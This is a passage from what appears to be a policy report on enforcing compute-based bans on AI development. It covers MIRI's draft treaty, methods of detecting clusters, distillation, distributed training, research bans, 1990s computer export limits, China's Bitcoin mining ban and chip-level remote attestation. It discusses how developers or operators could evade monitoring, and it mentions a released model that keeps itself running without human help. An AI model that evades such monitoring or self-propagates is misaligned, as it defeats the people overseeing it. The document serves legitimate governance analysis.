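| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A regulator could leave a threshold unchanged for a decade under the lowest estimate but would have to revise it about once a year under the highest.

The formula assumes that *g* stays constant, that the savings apply to a cluster of this size, and that the cluster's owner can get the latest methods and data. Companies keep many of their methods secret, which would delay an outsider, and a ban that restricted research would lower *g*. But the formula also holds the hardware fixed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so a developer with a fixed budget and no limit on chips would reach the same point sooner.

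The same page reports that compute for training frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A developer who never buys another chip would therefore fall further behind the frontier every year, even while becoming able to train models that were once at the frontier. This widening gap would satisfy a monopolist who only wants to keep a lead, but not a government that fears a particular ability, because the developer could still reach that ability later.

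### Running a finished model

Memory is usually the main limit on which models a home computer can run, because a model's weights have to fit in it. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated what would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500. Developers can compress a model by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. At about 4 bits per weight, the card has room for about 40 billion weights plus working memory for a fairly short conversation. Models that reason at length need more working memory, which would leave room for only about 25 billion weights.

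Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models that fit on such a card with the best models of any kind. The open-weight models lagged by an average of six to eight months on three measures and about a year on the fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

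The AI that a laptop can run has also improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most Apple offered throughout the period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on a widely used index rose from 10 to 47. A score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20, so the article overstates the result when it calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. Still, the increase shows that a computer can become much more capable at AI years after its owner buys it. A ban enforced only at the point of sale would not account for this improvement.

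A shortage of memory chips in 2026 has raised the price of consumer hardware. The shortage slows the spread of new machines with enough memory for large models, but it does not affect the machines people already own.

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a single gaming card, but an organization with a few data-center GPUs can run them. Epoch AI found that these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer still, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

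Dangerous abilities matter more to a ban than average scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put these models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. That month Epoch AI also reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) had judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and another open model, Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

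The price of running models is falling quickly too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the most cost-effective models. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. For the weakest models, the price fell by a factor of only 1.7. But a cheaper model doesn't always fit on a smaller machine. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each word, which saves arithmetic, but the computer still has to store all of them.

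### Starting from someone else's model

A small developer can avoid most of the compute needed for training by building on a model someone else has trained. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer weights and took about 3% as much compute to train.

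In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek similarly used its reasoning model R1 to improve a model with about 33 billion weights from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. According to scores that Epoch AI collected, the Qwen model scored 47% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek's version scored 62%. Both versions fit on an RTX 5090.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model a little further, usually on examples of a particular task. Distillation often takes this form, but the examples can also come from people. The compute involved is easy to estimate. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that the model reads, and the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic again. That comes to about 6 FLOP per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 100 million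 tokens therefore takes:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The sixteen H100s would finish this job in about 20 minutes. It needs roughly 1/500 of the 10²² FLOP that took them a week, so a threshold near 10²² FLOP would miss it unless the compute used to train the original model also counted toward the total.

Both shortcuts depend on somebody else having done the compute-intensive training. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't by itself take them past the frontier. Under a worldwide halt, outsiders could copy only the models that already existed, because there would be no new teacher models. A monopolist would keep producing stronger ones and would have to protect their answers as well as their weights, since a student model can learn from the answers alone.

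## What enforcement costs as the permitted limit is lowered

When a dangerous capability takes less compute to reach, a ban has to cover smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find and belong to more people. The most detailed public design for such a ban is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which is meant to prevent *superintelligence*, or AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the treaty's full text and explains most of the numbers in it.

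### The draft treaty and its limit of 16 chips

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand, let inspectors see the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

The upper limit is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning would stay legal because it takes far less than that.

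Nobody can see a run's total FLOP from outside the building, so the draft also limits hardware. Any set of AI chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s must be kept at a declared site, where inspectors can monitor how the chips are used. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together on a job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

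The limit is set at 16 H100s partly because that many chips need a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed under the limit could therefore train a small model but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one. Price is another reason, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues remark that nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old game consoles.

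They also admit that they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be infeasible to find. They would consider 8 if 16 turned out to be too permissive. The limit therefore depends on both the size of cluster that investigators can find and the size that is dangerous, and those sizes may not stay close.

The limit is closer to ordinary equipment in memory than in price. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, as much as forty RTX 5090 gaming cards or ten MacBook Pros with 128 gigabytes each. An office with eleven such laptops might count as a covered cluster if the treaty treated them as AI chips. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex that hasn't been written yet.

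### What finds a cluster of each size

Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding those below 100. Their timetable for registering clusters also runs from largest to smallest. The table shows this timetable and the power that the chips alone would draw, at 700 watts per H100.

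| H100-equivalents | Power draw of the chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 32 years | Never |

At the top of the table, enforcement can rely mostly on satellites. Their images show the building, its electrical substation, the transmission lines and the waste heat. This hardly intrudes on anyone, and even private researchers can do it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at only 86 sites. The researchers started with the biggest sites and are still adding others, so the missing 56% doesn't mean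 that large sites are well hidden. Satellites can't count chips, though. For sites smaller than the record holders, Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth only 80% of the time, so inspectors would still have to go inside.

A site with 10,000 chips is still visible from above, but more buildings look like it. Power data help narrow the search because electricity companies know which customers use megawatts. Aluminum smelters and desalination plants also use that much, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all the smelters to make sure nobody has turned one into a data center.

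At a limit of 1,000 chips, power data are no longer useful and satellites help only somewhat. Investigators would instead collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, and interview the technicians who build data centers and maintain their cooling systems. The search would now include university laboratories and startups, most of which have done nothing wrong.

When the limit falls to around 100 chips, the sales records also become less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips may have no paper trail. The proposed tools resemble ordinary policing of contraband. Officers would pose as buyers and sellers, watch repair shops and infiltrate smuggling networks. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site.

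For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the proposal gives even inspections and interviews the lower of its two useful ratings. An inspector who enters the right room will recognize a server, but someone has to know which room to inspect. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. The timetable allows two years for this stage, but the treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and move every covered cluster. If the timetable is right, the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic.

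Apart from compulsory reporting by owners, informants are the only source that Scher and colleagues rate as equally useful at every cluster size down to 16 chips, for both domestic police and foreign verifiers. The draft treaty would protect informants and their relatives from retaliation and offer them asylum. The equal rating seems generous for small clusters, because one person could run 16 chips, while a project with 100,000 employs hundreds of people who might talk. All of these ratings are judgments by people who favor the treaty, and none is based on trials.

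### How many sites a lower limit allows

A simple calculation shows how the search grows. If every site of interest holds at least *L* chips, then *N* sites hold at least *N* × *L* chips between them. That can't be more than the total stock *S*, so:

*N* ≤ *S* / *L*

If the permitted limit is cut to a tenth, ten times as many sites could be large enough to reach it. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s were sold through 2025. That is enough for at most 2,020 sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s each, 20,200 sites with 1,000, 202,000 with 100, or about 1.26 million with 16.

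For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The maximum at a 10,000-chip limit is about three times that number, and at a 16-chip limit it is about 1,800 times.

The real number of sites is far lower, because most chips are in very large data centers. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if inspectors could account for all of those companies' compute, the other 29% could fill about 366,000 sites of 16 chips each.

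Authorities can reduce the cost of monitoring by moving chips into fewer buildings, which is why the draft tells countries not to spread them over too many. This doesn't make searches cheaper, because the people authorities are looking for haven't declared their chips. Searchers also have to check many places that turn out to contain nothing.

The treaty would send new chips straight from the factory to monitored sites, so only chips that escaped tracking could end up in hidden clusters. A million smuggled H100s, the high end of the estimated range for China, would make up to 62,500 sets of 16. Delay makes enforcement harder because any chip sold before the treaty takes effect may have to be found later. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

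Meanwhile, better methods would push the limit down. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the size of the clusters that inspectors must monitor falls threefold as well. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would reach a single H100 after:

*t* = ln(16) / ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

If the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would take 1.2 years. At one chip, the proposal's timetable lists "Never", and none of its search tools works. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic. The draft starts with a safety margin, since models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far been harmless, so the limit wouldn't have to fall immediately. Some methods also save less compute on small machines than on large ones. But a safety margin only delays the problem by the years of progress it represents.

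### Why inference is harder to stop

A large training run needs fast links between its chips, so inspectors can limit training by restricting those links. With the methods of 2025, chips joined by slow cables can run finished models but can't practically train large ones. However, restricting the links can't stop a chip from running forbidden models while still letting it run permitted ones.

The draft allows an unmonitored set of chips to have up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the top open models. Scher and colleagues accept this because, as of August 2025, they did not think running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. If a later model were dangerous to run, the limit would have to fall below the amount of memory needed to hold it, and compressing the model would reduce that amount further.

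Deleting the model wouldn't settle the matter either. Barnett explains that normal training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. A developer could keep one and claim to have deleted everything, and rival governments couldn't verify even a truthful claim. Barnett therefore thinks that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, its developer's inference should be monitored, whether or not anyone has released the model.

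*The Closing Window* places this problem among 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett sorts them into four groups:

- **Hardware:** governments lose track of existing chips or of new production, or operators defeat the monitors.
- **Training thresholds:** developers learn to train across scattered sites, methods improve, a new approach to AI needs far less compute, or restrictions on research fail.
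- **Dangerous models:** someone develops such a model, someone releases it, or a released model can keep itself running without human help.
- **Politics:** the public comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, countries refuse verification, nobody punishes violations, or relations between the major powers change.

Barnett rates five of these as almost impossible to reverse: better methods, new approaches to AI, and all three developments involving dangerous models. Each leaves behind knowledge or files that people can copy. Researchers who have learned an algorithm will still know it after a government seizes their smuggled chips. In the table, Barnett rates the spread of hardware as only "difficult" to reverse, but writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

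Barnett warns that controls based on compute would probably fail if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows when that would happen, and Barnett sees no reliable warning sign of it.

### Training spread over many sites

Limits on cluster size are based on the assumption that chips must be close together to train a large model, because they normally exchange results at every step. In *distributed training*, groups of chips in different places work on the same model. Newer methods let each group train its own copy for many steps before the groups combine their changes, which greatly reduces the data they have to send.

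An early example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines on three continents. By the company's figures, the machines were 83% as efficient as they would have been without any communication between sites, and 96% as efficient when all of them were in the United States. The model read about a trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run took:

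6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

INTELLECT-1's training compute falls within the range that the draft treaty would monitor and is about 1/17 of the amount it would prohibit. Frontier runs now use thousands of times as much compute, so INTELLECT-1 shows that distributed training works, but not that it works at the frontier. Epoch AI says that training across several data center campuses is still uncommon and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale. But Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups both keep publishing better methods, partly because companies have their own reasons to want them. A company that can combine several campuses doesn't have to find enough land and electricity in one place.

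Distributed training doesn't reduce the total compute needed, but it matters to a ban because it weakens the link between the size of a cluster and the size of the model it can be used to train. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft treaty already does, or lowering the limit on their size. Internet providers could also look for traffic that resembles a training run. This would mean monitoring the connections of many customers who have nothing to do with AI, and Barnett doubts that it would work against a competent adversary.

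### Banning research instead

Critics say that a ban must keep expanding, and the treaty's designers, Scher and colleagues, agree with them about the underlying trend. They write that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the measures that a halt might need and puts restrictions on consumer computers in the lowest category, for measures without even working prototypes.

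So, to stop the methods from improving, the institute's draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on distributed training. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. A country could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

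Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting AI research as well as hardware. Steady progress in algorithms would require lowering the hardware limit repeatedly. Sudden advances could require lowering it with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. A different approach to AI might also need so little compute that no limit on chips would prevent it. They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt work. A research ban might need to prevent less work than they expect if limits on compute slow research by themselves, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

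Enforcing the ban would require governments to track people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and follow changes in their employment, and some organizations would have foreign auditors on site. Monitored training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. Barnett and colleagues consider it feasible to track key researchers, including their location and affiliation, with existing technology. They also list surveillance of researchers' own computers, which would take significant work to implement. The loss of privacy would fall on a much smaller group than the general public, who would keep their unmonitored machines.

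The size of the group depends on where the line falls. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and between a few million and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two large governments could manage to interview 5,000 people regularly. If a few unknown programmers could make the next important discovery, the list would have to be far longer, much as the list of possible sites grows when fewer chips are enough.

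Governments have restricted scientific research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. In the 1990s, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which made them less likely to work for countries that wanted a bomb. Nuclear secrecy had the advantage that knowing how to build a bomb is of little use without uranium or plutonium. A ban on AI research would lack this advantage, because researchers can test many ideas on an ordinary computer.

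A monopolist would face a different version of this problem because its own researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, and each one that leaked would reduce the amount of hardware a rival needed. It would have to keep those methods secret for as long as the monopoly lasted, while the participants in a worldwide halt would at least agree not to look for them.

Both would have trouble with AI systems that can do research themselves. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once such systems exist, and AI companies are racing to build them. To stop the research, a government would then have to monitor inference after all, so that it knew what people's models were working on.

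## Earlier attempts to police computing power: export limits of the 1990s and China's mining ban

No government has tried to enforce a ban like the draft treaty's, but two have restricted computing power in other ways. In the 1990s the United States limited the speed of the computers its companies could sell to many countries. In 2021 China banned one use of computers, cryptocurrency mining.

### A speed limit for exports

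The United States and its allies had restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War. By the 1990s, American officials worried more about computers that could help countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan design nuclear weapons or break codes. They chose to measure performance in *millions of theoretical operations per second* (MTOPS) to separate these machines from ordinary ones.

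Officials calculated the measure from the hardware alone, mainly from how fast each processing element could work and how many bits it handled at a time (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s, although the measure also counts other kinds of operation. A present-day laptop that performs 10¹² FLOP/s would score about a million MTOPS.

The limit rose repeatedly. From 1996, the rules sorted countries into tiers, and Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The first two figures below come from Goodman and colleagues, and the rest come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

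| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Sales it covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, by agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers, by agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
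| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

The last limit is nearly 1,000 times the first, so the limit doubled about every 13 months. This figure is rough because the rules also changed in other ways. Even at that rate, officials had trouble keeping up with faster computers. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, challenged President Clinton to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Five years later William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told the Senate that the average desktop PC was faster than the 195 MTOPS that had once defined a supercomputer (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998).

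### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for customers such as graphic designers, on August 31, 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* puts the 450-megahertz version at 2,775 MTOPS, while the Arms Control Association put desktops with Intel's Pentium III chip at about 1,300.

The G4 was well below the new limit of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, but it exceeded a second limit, set by a 1997 law. A company had to notify the Commerce Department before it sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Four government departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the company needed a license. The law also required officials to check on these computers after delivery. This procedure was manageable for a company that sold a few supercomputers a year, but it made little sense for a computer sold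 in shops.

The government already knew that the figure was out of date. In July it had told Congress that it would raise the notification limit to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law imposed a six-month wait, so the rule in the Federal Register (1999) delayed the increase. *Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (2000), given on behalf of a coalition of computer companies that included Apple, said that Apple could not sell the G4 in more than 50 countries until January 2000. The G4 was missing when Apple showed its new products in Hong Kong in October 1999, according to Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999). Apple used the restriction to promote the G4, with a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer. It also advertised that the government had classified the G4 as a weapon, which was misleading because the rules covered many civilian goods with possible military uses.

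### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They argued that at any given time, governments can't control who gets computers below a certain level of performance, at least at a cost they would accept. This level is the *lower bound* for a sensible limit. Trying to control slower machines would burden companies and damage the credibility of the rules without keeping the machines from anyone determined to get them.

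Price and size affect where the bound lies, because small, cheap machines sell in large numbers and are easy to move. Computer companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Tracking is harder when dealers handle sales, and harder still when owners resell old machines. Buyers can also evade a limit by buying a slow version and upgrading it. Silicon Graphics, for example, had sold several thousand of its Challenge computers, partly through dealers, and a customer could buy a small one below the limit and later add processors without the company's help.

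Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They assumed a new model would become uncontrollable about two years after release, once enough copies were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

A useful limit must also be low enough to block something that matters. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers and scientists for the slowest computer that could do each military job, and found one group of jobs that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. Their own forecast implied that computers nobody could control would be fast enough for the first group in a year or two. They also noted that the computing power needed for a given job tends to fall as algorithms improve, which AI researchers now call algorithmic progress.

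In a 1998 follow-up with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman and Wolcott concluded that export controls were still workable but much weaker. It had become hard to find an extremely important application that a country of concern would actually pursue and that needed a computer the government could still control.

### Why the government raised the limits

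The Clinton administration drew heavily on *Building on the Basics* when it relaxed the rules in October 1995. Reinsch later defended this policy by noting that companies had sold thousands of computers with speeds between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS but only some hundreds above 10,000. He did not expect the rules to keep machines much slower than 10,000 MTOPS from a well-funded weapons program. The figures fit the 1995 forecast fairly well.

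Reinsch also argued that losing control of these machines did little harm. The United States had built the weapons in its arsenal with computers slower than 1,000 MTOPS, and skill, test data and manufacturing mattered more than computing speed. American computer companies earned about half their revenue abroad, and the armed forces depended on their products.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 rules lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), Harold Johnson of GAO also criticized officials for basing new limits on what manufacturers said they would soon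 mass-produce. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, called this "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Thompson had a point. If a government treats a machine as uncontrollable because its own companies plan to sell a great many, it has decided to allow those sales before considering the danger.

Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, told the same hearing that leaky controls can still be worthwhile. Soviet buyers had often obtained Western equipment, but without training, manuals or spare parts it was sometimes useless within six months. This argument was stronger for old supercomputers than for their replacements, which Goodman and colleagues describe as designed to run for years with little or no help from the manufacturer.

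Enforcement was difficult even for the machines that remained under export controls. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia got 16 IBM computers into a nuclear weapons laboratory without the required licenses, and that a Chinese military institute obtained a computer from a Sun Microsystems distributor in Hong Kong. Diplomats eventually got the Russian machines moved to a civilian center and the Chinese one returned. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections. An inspection could confirm where a computer was, but Johnson warned that its owner could easily hide how it was being used.

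Buyers could also link several permitted computers into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues thought most clusters were uncontrollable, but found them poor at problems such as weather prediction, in which the processors must constantly exchange data. By 2001, GAO and two expert panels had recommended that the government stop using MTOPS, but it kept raising the limit. In a rule in the Federal Register (2000), the government had defended 28,000 MTOPS as a "realistic and enforceable control level". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), companies could ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license to all but embargoed countries.

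### The same squeeze on AI thresholds

The 1995 framework applies directly to compute thresholds. Let *L* be the most computing power that people can obtain without the government being able to stop them, and let *A* be the least that a dangerous application needs. A limit *T* can work only if:

*L* < *T* ≤ *A*

Suppose *L* grows by a factor *h* each year and *A* falls by a factor *g*. The range of workable limits disappears after:

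*t* = ln(*A*/*L*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

For an AI example, suppose that governments can't find clusters worth less than sixteen H100s, and that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The cluster would need about 200 years. If nobody would run a training job for longer than two years, *A* is 100 times *L*. With the compute requirement falling threefold a year and chips improving by 49% a year for the same price, the range would close in:

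*t* = ln(100) / (ln 3 + ln 1.49) ≈ 3.1 years

If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the answer would be 1.7 years. A government can gain time by slowing either trend, which is why the draft treaty restricts both research and chip sales. The American export rules slowed neither trend because they left companies free to develop faster computers and sell them at home, so the lower bound kept rising.

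By the late 1990s, factories around the world could make the microprocessors in fast computers, and most large machines used the same chips as workstations. Today only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the lower bound for AI may rise more slowly if governments track those chips from the factory.

The export rules are evidence against one version of the escalation argument. When ordinary computers reached the limit, the US government raised it instead of trying to lock the computers. But officials had decided that the extra computing power was not decisive for weapons. If they had believed that any fast desktop could cause a catastrophe, raising the limit would have been a much harder choice.

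### China's ban on mining

China's mining ban tested whether a state with strong powers could stop one kind of computing within its borders. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. That September the state planning agency and other bodies ordered local governments to stop new mining projects and phase out existing ones.

Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle, and most join a *pool*, which combines their guesses and shares the income. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of miners in several cooperating pools. More recent figures come from companies that follow the industry.

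| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining | Source and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% | Cambridge; the pools may not have been typical |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge; the pools may not have been typical |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge; miners could hide behind foreign servers |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge; miners could hide behind foreign servers |
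| October 2025 | About 14% | Hashrate Index; relies partly on private industry information |

The estimate of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's estimate for September 2021 was back at 22%, and miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had kept working and disguised their location. But much of the mining did stop. The total computing power in use worldwide, which can be estimated from how fast new Bitcoin blocks appear, regardless of where the miners are, fell by about half between May and early July 2021.

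The recent figure is uncertain too. Another company, CryptoQuant, put China's share in late 2025 at 15% to 20%. Both companies' estimates imply that a large illegal industry still existed more than four years after the ban, although China's share remained far below its earlier level.

### How officials looked for miners

Chinese officials found large mines by their electricity use. In June 2021 Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites. Inner Mongolia had already opened a hotline for tips from the public. In Jiangsu, regulators looked for internet traffic between miners and mining pools and reported about 4,500 suspicious internet addresses. Roughly a fifth belonged to state bodies, so some people were breaking the ban with the state's own computers and electricity.

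Miners adapted by spreading their machines over small sites, routing traffic through servers abroad, or buying power from small hydroelectric stations off the main grid. Some remote regions, such as Xinjiang, produce more electricity than they can send elsewhere, so a local power producer may welcome a miner as a customer. Officials could also profit. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced a former senior official in Jiangxi province to life in prison for taking bribes and for abusing his office to help a mining company.

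### Mining compared with AI training

Mining in secret is easier than training a large model in secret. Mining machines don't need fast links with one another, as the chips in a large training run do, so each machine earns about as much in a shed as in a warehouse. Mining also pays almost immediately, whereas a developer spends months paying for chips and electricity before having a model to use or sell. In these respects, a ban on large training runs should be easier to enforce than China's mining ban was.

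Equipment used for AI is harder to identify than equipment used for Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine, so an inspector who finds a running machine knows its purpose. A rack of GPUs might be training an AI model or running a weather model.

The biggest difference is that a ban on AI development could tolerate far less evasion than China's mining ban. Police can stop a mining machine from earning by unplugging it, but seizing a cluster does not disable copies of a model already trained on it. China could count its ban as a success after cutting most of its mining, even with 14% of the world's total still running there. If only 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 escaped control, 202,000 H100-equivalents would be available for unauthorized use. If someone could link them all in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, a computation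 that would take sixteen H100s about 200 years. This is a worst case, since hidden chips would probably be scattered, but a government that feared a single dangerous model could not accept anything like the leakage that China did.

Miners also shipped machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan, and by the end of 2021 the world's total mining power had recovered. That result could satisfy a country that wanted mining off its own territory. But an AI model trained abroad would be just as dangerous as one trained at home, so a country trying to halt AI would need the main destinations for chips and researchers to join the ban.

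## Remote attestation and licensing built into chips

Export inspectors in the 1990s had little way of telling what a computer was doing. Several proposals for AI would have the chip itself provide evidence of what it is doing. They build on *remote attestation*, in which a device proves to a distant party what software it is running. With small additions, the same hardware can make a chip stop working unless someone approves its use.

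### How a chip proves what it is running

The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, a long random number, by permanently setting microscopic fuses inside it. The key never leaves the chip. The manufacturer also certifies a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not forge them. Nvidia's H100 already has such keys, as the computer scientist Samar Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

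When the chip starts, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer built into the circuits, so the owner can't replace it. Before this program starts the next piece of software, it calculates that software's *hash*, a fixed-length number (often 256 bits) that depends on every bit of the file. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Each piece of software then hashes the next before running it.

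The chip combines these measurements in a protected register, *R*, which starts at zero. Each measurement *m* updates it:

*R*ₙ = hash(*R*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ)

The final value therefore depends on every piece of software and the order in which they ran. Suppose an owner replaces the second piece with a version that conceals training. The first piece has already measured the replacement, so *R*₂ and every later value no longer match the approved ones. The replacement can add further measurements, but finding one that returns the register to an approved value would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

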